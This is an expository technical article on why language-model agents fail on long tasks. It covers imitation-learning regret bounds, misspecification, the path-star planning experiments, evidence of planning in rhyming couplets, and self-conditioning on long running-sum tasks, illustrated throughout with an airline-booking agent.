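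| Chance of recovery per step | After 10 steps | After 69 steps | After 693 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

At 10 steps the three agents are hard to tell apart, but at 693 steps one almost always fails and another almost always succeeds. We can therefore learn little about long tasks from short tests. Recovery takes time, and if the agent in the last row makes no progress while it is off track, it needs about 10 per cent more steps to finish the same work.

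The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, raised a similar objection, asking LeCun whether the truths in the training data might pull a model back. LeCun replied that developers can train a model to answer most common questions, but they can't cover all possible prompts, and the model may produce nonsense on the rest. For an agent, this is a reason to expect r to be low, since a mistake may create a context unlike anything in training. But it doesn't show that r is zero, and the table shows how much difference even a small r makes.

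Miranda proposes fitting both models to measured success rates at different lengths, but reports no results. Miranda argues that if the model with recovery fits better, researchers needn't abandon token-by-token generation and should compare token-by-token systems with and without a program that checks their steps.

### How a clone drifts

LeCun's argument takes p as given. Theorists of imitation ask where p comes from, and how it depends on the training data and on the length of the task. Let H be the number of steps in a session, called the horizon, and J(π) the average total reward of policy π. If π* is the expert and π̂ is its clone, the clone's regret is J(π*) − J(π̂), the reward it loses compared with the expert. (Mohri and colleagues used the same word for a comparison with the best fixed action.)

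Suppose that in situations taken from the expert's records, the clone chooses a different action in a fraction ε of steps. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the clone's regret can grow with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the bound as

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ R × H × ε

where R is the largest possible total reward and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The clone departs from the expert about Hε times per session, and each departure can cost at most R. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals H and the bound becomes H²ε.

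For example, let ε be 0.001, and suppose that a clone earns 1 for each correct step and nothing from its first mistake onwards. It loses about 0.055 on average in a 10-step session and 4.9 in a 100-step session, so a session ten times as long loses almost 90 times as much. This is because a longer session has more steps at which the first mistake could come, and more reward left to lose after it.

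This clone's probability of a perfect session is still pⁿ. When the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, R is 1 and the bound grows in proportion to H. The same agent can therefore have a probability of success that falls exponentially and a loss of reward that grows quadratically.

The bound is pessimistic because the log contains few examples of what to do after a mistake. The clone's error rate may be 0.001 in the situations the clerks faced, but it could be anything after the clone opens the wrong reservation. A process with only three states can produce Ross and Bagnell's worst case.

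In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reaches, and the training data includes these answers. For the airline, a clerk would go through the agent's own sessions and write down the right command at each point, including those after a mistake.

How much DAgger helps depends on how costly a mistake is to put right. The recoverability parameter, μ, is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With Q*(s, a) as the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the expert,

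μ = the maximum, over all states and actions, of Q*(s, expert's action) − Q*(s, a)

counting a difference as zero if the other action is better than the expert's. DAgger's regret bound is proportional to μH, where the bound for cloning is proportional to RH. A search on the wrong date costs little however long the session, but cancelling the passenger's only ticket when the new flight is full may cost the whole reward. μ is then as large as R, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

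### Why length can drop out

For years the quadratic bound seemed to show that cloning suits long tasks poorly unless an expert corrects the learner as it goes. Foster and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, ordinary log loss removes the problem. Let n now be the number of recorded sessions and |Π| the number of different policies the model can represent. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

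J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

H doesn't appear in this bound. With a million possible policies, 10,000 sessions, a pass-or-fail reward and δ = 0.05, the clone's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether the sessions have 10 steps or 1,000.

The proof considers whole sessions. Until the clone and the expert first disagree, they have taken the same actions, so the clone has not drifted into unfamiliar situations. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same in the clone's sessions as in the expert's, and the log of the expert's sessions provides evidence about it. After a disagreement the clone can lose at most R, so its regret is at most R times the chance of any disagreement. Foster and colleagues show that training with log loss reduces this chance roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of H.

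If a given number of sessions limits disagreement to 1 per cent of sessions, the error rate is about one per 1,000 steps in 10-step sessions but one per 10,000 in 100-step sessions. Longer sessions contain more decisions, so each one rules out more of the policies that err. LeCun's argument holds p fixed as n grows, but here p rises just fast enough to offset the extra steps.

The result depends on several conditions. The model must be able to represent the expert exactly. The total reward must stay bounded as sessions get longer, as it does with a pass-or-fail score. (If each step earns its own reward, regret grows in proportion to H, which is still better than H².) The number of policies the model can represent must not grow with H, which is plausible when the model uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. The recorded sessions must be as long as those the agent will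 face, so the result doesn't cover an airline that trains on 10-step sessions and deploys the agent on 100-step ones.

Human clerks sometimes choose differently in the same situation. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound whose main term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sessions, so halving that term takes four times as many sessions. If the total reward is bounded, the task's length still doesn't matter. If each step earns its own reward, the number of sessions needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

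The numbers in the bound are not useful for a real language model. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has so many possible settings that the bound guarantees nothing until the log holds more than 600 billion sessions. Models learn from much less data, so simply counting possible policies must greatly overstate how much they need. The theorem is better read as showing that the length of a task alone need not cause errors to build up.

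Imperfect training can also make the guarantee weaker for longer sessions. The guarantee holds if the model's log loss over a whole session is close to the lowest possible. If its loss is 0.001 above the minimum on every token, the total excess is 0.1 over 100 tokens and 10 over 10,000. So a developer can't conclude that long sessions are safe just because the gap per token is equally small at every length.

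### Robots, games and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning neural-network experts with networks of the same design, so each clone could in principle match its expert. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average never exceeded 1. In Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, regret hardly changed as they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beam Rider, regret fell slightly with longer sessions, which they suggest is because longer recordings contain more examples.

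The text task gave a different result. The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style transformer to complete strings of three kinds of bracket, closing each in the right order, and then cloned it. A string scored 1 if valid and 0 otherwise. With a fixed number of recordings, regret rose with the number of symbols to complete. The paper's introduction describes performance on text as largely independent of length, but its results section reports this rise.

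Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings need a more complicated expert, so the policy class has to grow and the theorem no longer predicts that regret stays flat as length increases. In support, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights rose with length. It rose much less in a simple driving game, where regret also increased only slightly. The weight measure is only an indirect sign of complexity, but the explanation is plausible, because walking for 500 steps takes the same skill as walking for 50, whereas a longer string of brackets requires the model to keep track of more.

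The experiments also provide little evidence that log loss in particular makes the difference. On Walker2d and the driving game, clones trained on squared error did about as well. The researchers couldn't get squared-error training to work on the Atari game, and they suspect a problem with their set-up.

### When no available model fits

Misspecification is the case in which no model in the class being trained can represent the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that length then matters again, even with unlimited data. They measure the gap between two distributions over whole sessions with the squared Hellinger distance,

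D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

where the sum is over all possible sessions x. It is 0 if the distributions match and 2 if they never overlap. The approximation factor, C, compares the trained model with the best one in the class:

D²(trained model, expert) ≤ C × D²(best model in the class, expert) + an error that vanishes with more data

If C is 1, training finds a model as good as any available. For next-token prediction with log loss, C can grow at least in proportion to H.

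An invented example shows how. Suppose the airline's clerks are perfectly predictable and the developer must choose between two models. Model A copies the clerks exactly in 99 per cent of sessions, but in the other 1 per cent, which involve pets, it gives each of the clerk's commands a probability of only 0.1. Model B copies every command except one fare decision per session, to which it gives a probability of 0.5. Model A fails in at most 1 per cent of sessions and model B in half of them. Their average log losses per session are:

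| Commands per session | Model A | Model B | Model with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.69 | A |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Almost a tie |
| 100 | 2.30 | 0.69 | B |

Model A can fail a pet session only once, but log loss penalises it again at every command in that session. In long sessions these penalties outweigh its good behaviour everywhere else, so training selects the much worse model. Training on more logs would not change this. The problem is an argument for scale, because a larger model that could handle both pets and fares would remove it.

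Changing the loss would not fully solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for any training method that adds up a loss for each step, there is a case in which C grows at least in proportion to H. But the best model in that case is only 2⁻ᴴ away from the expert. At 20 steps this is about one in a million, and multiplying it by 20 still leaves a negligible error. They acknowledge this weakness. The models in the theorem also have separate parameters for each step, unlike a transformer. Their result for ordinary log loss is more worrying in practice because it allows the best model to be further from the expert. If the best model's squared distance is ε², the trained model's can be on the order of ε²H, up to a constant ceiling.

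How one measures the gap also matters. Foster and colleagues had shown that regret doesn't grow with task length if some model is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure. This divergence becomes very large when a model gives a tiny probability to something the expert does. Model A would do very badly on it because of the pet sessions.

In principle, the recorded data contains enough information to avoid the growth. An existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, compares the probabilities that pairs of models give to whole sessions and limits how much any one session can count. Model A's pet sessions would then count only slightly against it, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C stays constant however long the sessions are. The method is hard to compute because it has to search for a model that compares well with every other model in the class.

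They also show that a better algorithm probably could not remove this difficulty entirely. For a simplified family of language models that choose each token using a weighted sum of fixed features, they prove that no efficient algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every power of H. The proof assumes, as some cryptographers do, that finding a hidden pattern in examples with random errors is hard. It does not rule out slower growth such as √H. For models with only two possible tokens, they found an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens together and reduces C to about H/K, but the computation it needs rises very steeply with K.

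### Actions on a continuous scale

Each of these results on log loss assumes that the clone can match the expert's action exactly, at least most of the time. A language model can do this because it chooses from a finite vocabulary, but a robot arm usually can't, because the force it applies will always differ slightly from the expert's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that these slight differences can grow exponentially.

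They consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control, so one would expect small errors to do little harm. The clone uses a "simple" policy, which means that its average action depends smoothly on the current state alone and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. They prove that for some tasks of this kind, a clone's error when it runs the system is at least of the order of

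1.05ᴴ × its smallest achievable error on the expert's data

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings don't show which system the clone faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would imitate either expert poorly. Any simple policy that imitates well will therefore destabilise one of the two systems, and small errors there will compound. No method that learns a simple policy only from the recordings can avoid this, even if it is given the reward.

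Roboticists already use a technique that can help, called action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and the robot carries them all out before the policy observes the state again. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built to be difficult for cloned policies. A policy cloned plainly with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which forms each action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions improved it further. Chunking works here because the system settles when left alone, and constant corrections from a slightly wrong policy prevent it from settling. The test was artificial, since applying no control at all led to larger errors at first but smaller ones in the end than any of the learned policies.

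More varied data can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors compound only to a limited degree under plain cloning if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings are spread widely enough around its usual path. Such recordings show how the expert acts when the robot is a little off course. But in systems that are unstable when left alone, they show that exponential error growth can be unavoidable for any method that has only the expert's recordings.

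### Where language-model agents fit

The exponential result doesn't apply to most of a language-model agent's work, because the agent chooses discrete tokens. An agent that operates a computer by clicking outputs screen coordinates, but a click two pixels off usually lands on the same button. A language model that controls a robot is closer to the continuous case, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values leaves errors that can still compound.

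Action chunking transfers badly to airline booking. An agent using it would write the search, the booking and the confirmation together, without reading the results in between. A robot may settle back into position without intervention, but a booking system doesn't correct a wrong date on its own.

The other results depend on whether the model can represent its expert. Language-model agents probably can't do so exactly, because the model has a limited size, the clerks may have seen notices that the model never sees, and harnesses such as Codex's replace part of a long history with something shorter. Rohatgi and colleagues' case is therefore the closest match, though the gap between model and expert is hard to measure. If the error behaves like ε²H, halving ε² allows tasks twice as long at the same level of error. The optimists find the same relationship in pⁿ, so scale could keep extending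 the length of tasks that agents can handle even if the model can't represent its expert exactly.

Longer agent tasks are also usually more complicated, which makes them more like the brackets than the walking robot. A 100-command session might involve several passengers, two airlines and a refund, and every choice has to fit the earlier ones. Success rates could fall on longer tasks because those tasks are harder, even if errors don't multiply. The theorems also compare the clone only with its expert, so even a clone with almost no regret will fail about as often as the clerks it imitates.

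All of these bounds concern agents that learn from an expert. Training on rewards also puts the agent in situations that its own mistakes create, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that reward-trained agents gained most after an inserted error. But unlike DAgger's expert, a pass-or-fail reward doesn't identify the right command, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply.

Recovery can even make a task easier to learn. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action can correct any mistake. A learner that only has recordings of the expert must learn the complicated pattern, which takes many sessions. A learner that can consult the expert while acting needs only a few, because it can do the first step badly and learn the correction. They concede that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows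 that copying an expert closely isn't always the easiest way to match the expert's results.

If an agent can repair most of its mistakes, its success on long tasks depends mainly on the ones it can't. For example, if it errs on 1 per cent of steps and immediately repairs 19 of every 20 errors, its chance of success over n steps is 0.9995ⁿ. That chance still falls exponentially, but it reaches 50 per cent at 1,386 steps, rather than at 69 steps without repairs.

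An agent also has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. Miranda gives the example of Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. If a checker catches nine in ten bad commands before they take effect, and each retry is a fresh attempt, the success rate of an agent with p = 0.99 falls to 50 per cent at about 687 steps. That is almost the same as for an unchecked agent that makes a tenth as many errors. The airline's database is a much weaker checker than Lean. It rejects a reservation number that doesn't exist but accepts one that belongs to another passenger.

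The airline can also make mistakes easier to undo. If its system kept the old ticket valid until the new booking went through, the agent would make just as many errors, but choosing a full flight would require another search rather than leave a passenger without a ticket.

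## Whether next-token training can teach a model to plan ahead

Suppose a passenger wants to fly from Dallas to a small island. Five flights leave Dallas, and each starts a different chain of connections, but only one chain reaches the island. A clerk has to work out which chain does before booking the first flight. The rest of the trip is easy to book, because each airport along the way has only one onward flight.

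Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that a model trained on records like these can learn every easy step but never learn the first one. On some tasks, they argue, training won't produce a model with a low error rate at each step. The separate worry that small errors multiply over a long task assumes that training has already achieved that low error rate.

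### A star with one right path

In next-token training, the model predicts each token from the recorded tokens before it, a practice known as teacher forcing. When it predicts the clerk's third booking, its input contains the clerk's first two bookings, even if the model would have predicted different ones.

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small task to show what can go wrong. Several paths lead outward from a central point, like the arms of a star, and every point has a random number. The input lists the links between points in random order, followed by the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. For a star with two arms, it might be:

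64→25, 7→31, 52→90, 7→18, 31→52, 18→64; start 7, goal 25

The correct path is 7, 18, 64, 25. It is easy to find by working backwards. The only link to 25 comes from 64, and the only link to 64 comes from 18, so the first step from the centre must be 18.

Teacher forcing gives the model an even easier way to predict most of the answer. To predict the number after 18, it can find the link that starts with 18 and copy the other end, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The shortcut works at every step except the first, where two links start from 7. Training on more examples wouldn't steer the model away from the shortcut, because it works on all of them.

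Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first step can still train it to work backwards, and that step provides very little guidance. Suppose the first step depends on five backward lookups, and the model could use any of ten rules for each, such as "take the number just before this one in the list" or "take the number three places before". There are then 100,000 possible combinations. A model with four lookups right and one wrong would usually end up at the wrong number, so training gives no signal that it is close. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the number of lookups. They concede that the star may be easier, since every lookup uses the same rule, and a model that tends to repeat one rule would have only ten possibilities to try.

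They trained models on 200,000 stars and tested them on new stars of the same shape. The table shows the results, in per cent, for GPT-2 Large, a pre-trained language model from 2019. The "first step only" column gives the accuracy of the first step. The three full-answer columns after "chance" count a path as correct only if every number is right.

| Arms | Numbers per path | Chance | Standard training | First step only | Answer reversed | Earlier answer tokens hidden |
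|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With standard training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random, and neither did a small transformer trained from scratch or Mamba, a network with a different design. Except on the 20-arm stars, the models had learned their training examples perfectly, presumably by memorising the first step of each one. GPT-2 Large had learned to follow a path without learning to choose one. When the researchers placed it on a random arm, it followed that arm to the end at least 99.7 per cent of the time, again except on the 20-arm stars.

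A developer could easily miss this failure by measuring only the average accuracy per step. On a star with two arms and 20 numbers per path, suppose a model guesses the first step and gets the other 18 right when given the correct earlier numbers. Its average accuracy per step is then 97 per cent, even though half of its paths lead to the wrong place.

### Reversing or hiding the answer

When the researchers reversed the answer, so that the model wrote 25, 64, 18, 7, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Each number then followed from the one before by a single lookup, so no step required foresight. The model was still learning by next-token prediction. As *Thinking into the Future* (2026) points out, predicting a text from left to right is only one way to break its probability into steps.

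The other change was to replace the earlier tokens of the answer with a dummy symbol, both in training and in use, so the model had to predict the whole path from the input alone. GPT-2 Large then solved several kinds of star almost perfectly. On the star the researchers tracked, it learned the later numbers on the path before the earlier ones, so it seems to have found the backward method by itself once the shortcut was gone.

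But hiding the answer made the task harder to learn. GPT-2 Large scored zero on the longest paths and on the stars with 20 arms, the small transformer solved only the simplest star, and Mamba solved none. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently.

The "first step only" column shows that the model failed even when the first step was all it had to predict, so there was no shortcut to learn. This suggests that the first step is hard to learn on its own, rather than easy to learn but blocked by the shortcut. The result supports the explanation that the later numbers contain the information the model needs, and that the shortcut stops the model from learning from them.

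The effect also appears in addition. When adding three-digit numbers, the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from the last, as in 478 + 523 = 1001. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small transformer learned addition from fewer examples when they hid the earlier digits of the answer, and from fewer still when they reversed the answer's digits. Standard training is therefore slower on addition, but it doesn't fail completely as it does on the star.

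They also conclude, correctly, that no program wrapped around the model can recover a plan the model never learned. Such a program could still complete the task by trial and error. On a star with five arms, a program that checks where each path ends and retries after a wrong one would need five attempts on average. The failed attempts would be acceptable if the agent were looking up flights, but not if it were buying them.

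The models were small even by 2024 standards, and Bachmann and Nagarajan say they did not test larger ones such as Llama 2. They also say that a model might solve the star-graph task if its pre-training had included worked examples of path-finding, and that it is unclear whether training on ordinary text causes similar failures. They conjecture that a model trained on novels would write arbitrary plot twists, because it learned to resolve twists only after seeing them set up.

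### What a next-token model can represent

The star experiment doesn't show that a model that writes one token at a time can't look ahead. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any text into next-token probabilities, including text written by a perfect planner. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this, and the hidden-answer models' success on some of the stars confirms it for those cases.

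Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out what the next-token probabilities of such a planner would have to contain. An energy-based model gives a score to a complete text and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. It looks ahead by design, because it judges the whole text at once. A token-by-token model gives a score to each possible next token. The two define the same probabilities if

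score of a token = its immediate score + V(the text with that token added)

where V(text) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over all possible next tokens. Because each V depends on the scores one step later, the value of every possible ending feeds back into the first choice.

Take the star with two arms, and suppose a path scores 4 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it follows the other arm, with all the credit coming at the last step. (For simplicity, ignore sequences that aren't paths.) Both first steps then have an immediate score of 0. But V is 4 after the right first step and 0 after the wrong one, so the right one has a probability of

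exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(0)) = 0.98

Blondel and colleagues also prove that, if both kinds of model can fit any probabilities, they have the same optimum when trained on the same data. For the star, this means that a model can reach the lowest possible loss over all stars only if it gets the first step right every time. A model that guesses therefore hasn't reached the minimum, and the next-token objective does favour planning. In a direct reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan, Blondel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in reaching the minimum, not in the objective.

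The same equivalence applies to training on rewards. When the reward is for a complete response, the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty is an energy-based model. Reward training can then be seen as an attempt to approximate that model with one that writes one token at a time.

This settles what such a model can represent, but it gives little evidence about what the model will learn in training. Calculating V exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and 100 possible numbers in each of five places give 10 billion continuations. A real network has to learn an efficient substitute for this sum, and the models failed to find that kind of method on the star. Blondel and colleagues say their equivalence result ignores errors from imperfect training and limited models. They confirmed the equivalence on very small models with short texts, where both kinds of model reached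 the same loss.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

There is direct evidence that some language models look ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found that the model had considered this ending well before it reached the end of the line, rather than writing most of the line without a plan and then looking for a rhyme.

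They built a second network that approximates the model's internal activity using 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of that line, which set up a comparison with a rabbit.

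To check that these features affected the writing, the researchers altered them in the original model. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit" instead. In another poem, adding a feature for "green" at the line break changed a second line about a peaceful night into one about a green meadow. Such changes at other positions in the couplet had no effect on the last word. Across a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time.

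This is strong evidence that the model can use a plan, but weaker evidence about how often it makes one. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their method may have missed plans in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also chose their published examples from cases where the method worked, and it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

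Results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* reports that, in many models, changing the internal activity can change a later rhyme or the answer to a question. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. They could read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and the signal grew stronger with size in all three families. But when they replaced that activity, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 depended on it.

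*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning. The same internal representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a representation of "accountant" should also make the model write "an" rather than "a" before it. Some models met this standard in simple cases. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering models towards a planned word brought out more planning in the larger ones.

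So scale seems to help, but a model can contain information about a later word without using it to choose the earlier ones. These studies also don't show at which stage of training the models learned to plan, and a released model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku has usually gone through several stages.

Rhymes may be easier to learn than the star because a model with only a rough idea of how a line will end can already predict the middle of the line slightly better, and training can build on that improvement. On the star, a nearly correct method is no better than a guess. If this explanation is right, next-token training should teach planning best where a vague plan already improves prediction. It should work poorly for the flight to the island, because knowing most of the route backwards from the island doesn't reveal which flight to take from Dallas.

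### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens from the same point, so it can't rely on seeing each one before predicting the next. One way to do this is to hide the earlier answer tokens. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested multi-token prediction on tasks with many correct answers, where the model has to produce new ones.

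They compare one of the tasks to inventing a joke such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers," the last word, before choosing spies and shoes. In the task, a hidden graph links parents to their children. The model receives examples that each list two children and then their shared parent, and it has to produce new ones.

The efficient method is to choose the parent internally first, then pick two of its children. But under teacher forcing, the model sees both children before it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. It then has to learn which children are siblings pair by pair. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are 1,000 parent-child links to learn, but about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

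Nagarajan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with either next-token loss alone or a mixture of next-token loss and hidden-token training. They then measured the share of each version's outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. The mixture scored higher on all four tasks, and nearly five times as high on two of them. Both versions wrote one token at a time when tested, so the difference came from training. The model trained on next tokens alone failed mostly by repeating its training examples.

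On three of the tasks, no change in the order of the tokens would make next-token prediction easy, so the fix that worked on the star can't be used. In one, the model has to write a scrambled list of links that would form a closed circle when put in order, and each link depends on all the others.

The failure is also milder than on the star, because next-token training did teach models these tasks, though inefficiently. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training data grows. This gives some support to people who trust in scale, although an airline may never have enough records of an unusual kind of trip. The benefits of multi-token training also depended on model size. Hidden-token training helped small transformers little or not at all. In news summarisation, larger models trained this way wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality, but the effect was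 not always noticeable on one of the two datasets.

Multi-token prediction falls outside the usual positions on how to make agents reliable. It learns from recorded data without practice or reward, but people who expect scale to be enough usually have next-token prediction in mind.

### Writing the plan down

A model can also avoid the problem by writing out its reasoning before it answers. On the star, it could write "25 comes from 64, and 64 comes from 18" and then give the path. Each part of the reasoning takes one lookup, and the first step of the answer is then already in the context. The near-perfect results on reversed answers suggest that models can easily learn this. Bachmann and Nagarajan recommend training on such reasoning and cite theoretical results showing that some tasks become learnable by next-token prediction once the data includes the intermediate steps.

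Their objection therefore applies mainly to records that show decisions without the steps that led to them. If the airline's log contains only the clerk's bookings, a model may learn to book each onward flight but only guess the first. If the clerk first searched for flights that arrive at the island, then for flights that connect to those, the log contains the backward search as a series of commands. An agent can learn to run the same searches, so it doesn't need to plan internally.

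Bachmann and Nagarajan don't see how to obtain good written reasoning for tasks such as writing stories, where authors rarely record how they planned a twist. Nagarajan and colleagues also doubt that a model can search efficiently by writing out its thoughts when there are very many possibilities, since it might have to list them one by one.

Training on rewards would not necessarily teach the model to plan. If a model answers the star problem without reasoning first, a pass-or-fail reward shows only whether its first step was right. Training on the first step alone gave the model at least that much information, and the model still failed. Rewards could help more if the developer let the agent search and reason before booking, and if the agent already sometimes searched backwards from the island.

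## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent with the right plan for reaching the island still has to carry it out without mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately by giving language models the plan and every fact they needed, which left only a series of easy steps. The models still failed surprisingly soon, and their errors became more frequent as the task went on.

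### Keeping a running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the researchers name one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−5), the correct replies are 12 and then 7. The model has nothing to plan, because the researchers choose the words, and it needs no knowledge from its training data.

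Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, telling them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts.

A model that got every turn right with probability 0.99 would still have a perfect record at turn 15 in 86 per cent of attempts. Accuracy per turn must therefore have dropped, and the measurements confirm that it did. The researchers count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't automatically make the later turns wrong.

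In both families, the number of turns before the success rate dropped below half rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off, even though the medium-sized models could already do a single turn almost perfectly. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may contain redundant circuits that cancel out each other's errors. They tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote among several answers from a smaller model, but it helped only slightly. They decided against fitting a formula to the trend because each family had at most four sizes.

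### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because the model's own mistakes accumulate in it. To separate these two possible causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with totals of their own and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

When all the earlier totals were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length does some harm. The drop was smaller for larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong totals, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. This effect, called self-conditioning, still appeared in the largest models.

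Sinha and colleagues link the effect to next-token prediction. A record full of wrong totals was probably kept by someone careless, so the most likely continuation is another wrong total. A model that writes one is predicting the text well but failing at the task. The problem persists in models that are better predictors, which makes it some of the best evidence for critics of the prediction view. However, the researchers wrote the wrong totals themselves, so the experiment shows how a history of mistakes affects a model, whoever made them, but doesn't measure how often a model's own mistakes start such a decline.

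They also looked for the effect in agents by reading existing notes on failed runs. They judged that about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages depend on subjective readings, and an early mistake can also ruin a run by leaving less time to finish.

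### Thinking before answering

Developers use rewards to train "thinking" models to write out their reasoning before each reply. Sinha and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and found that accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier total was wrong.

They offer two possible reasons. Training on rewards may make a model aim for the right answer rather than a plausible continuation, or it may help that the reasoning from earlier turns is removed from the context, so the model starts each turn afresh. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier totals. Reward training can't be enough by itself, since the same Qwen3 models, already trained on rewards, self-conditioned when thinking was switched off. Reasoning step by step isn't enough either, since models that did so only because they were prompted to were still affected by wrong totals in their history.

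In another test, the researchers gave a model the whole list of words in a single turn and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time.

| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, with thinking | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a thinking version of DeepSeek-V3 | over 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | under 4 |

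The models date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the gap between the last two rows is still informative. Numbers can in principle be added in parallel rather than in order, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and the models again did far better when they used it.

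Later studies vary the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a counter that goes up by one each turn, and they kept count. The two results are compatible because, as the paper points out, the running sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition every time, and a long series of steps does not cause failure if each step is easy enough.

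*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. Each call depended on earlier ones, so a single error could spoil the result. The study made the arithmetic reliable by comparing several answers to each basic operation. If each answer is right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, 196 single answers are all correct 14 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of three at every step raises this to 94 per cent. Voting hardly helped in the running sum, which suggests the model's repeated answers there tended to be wrong together.

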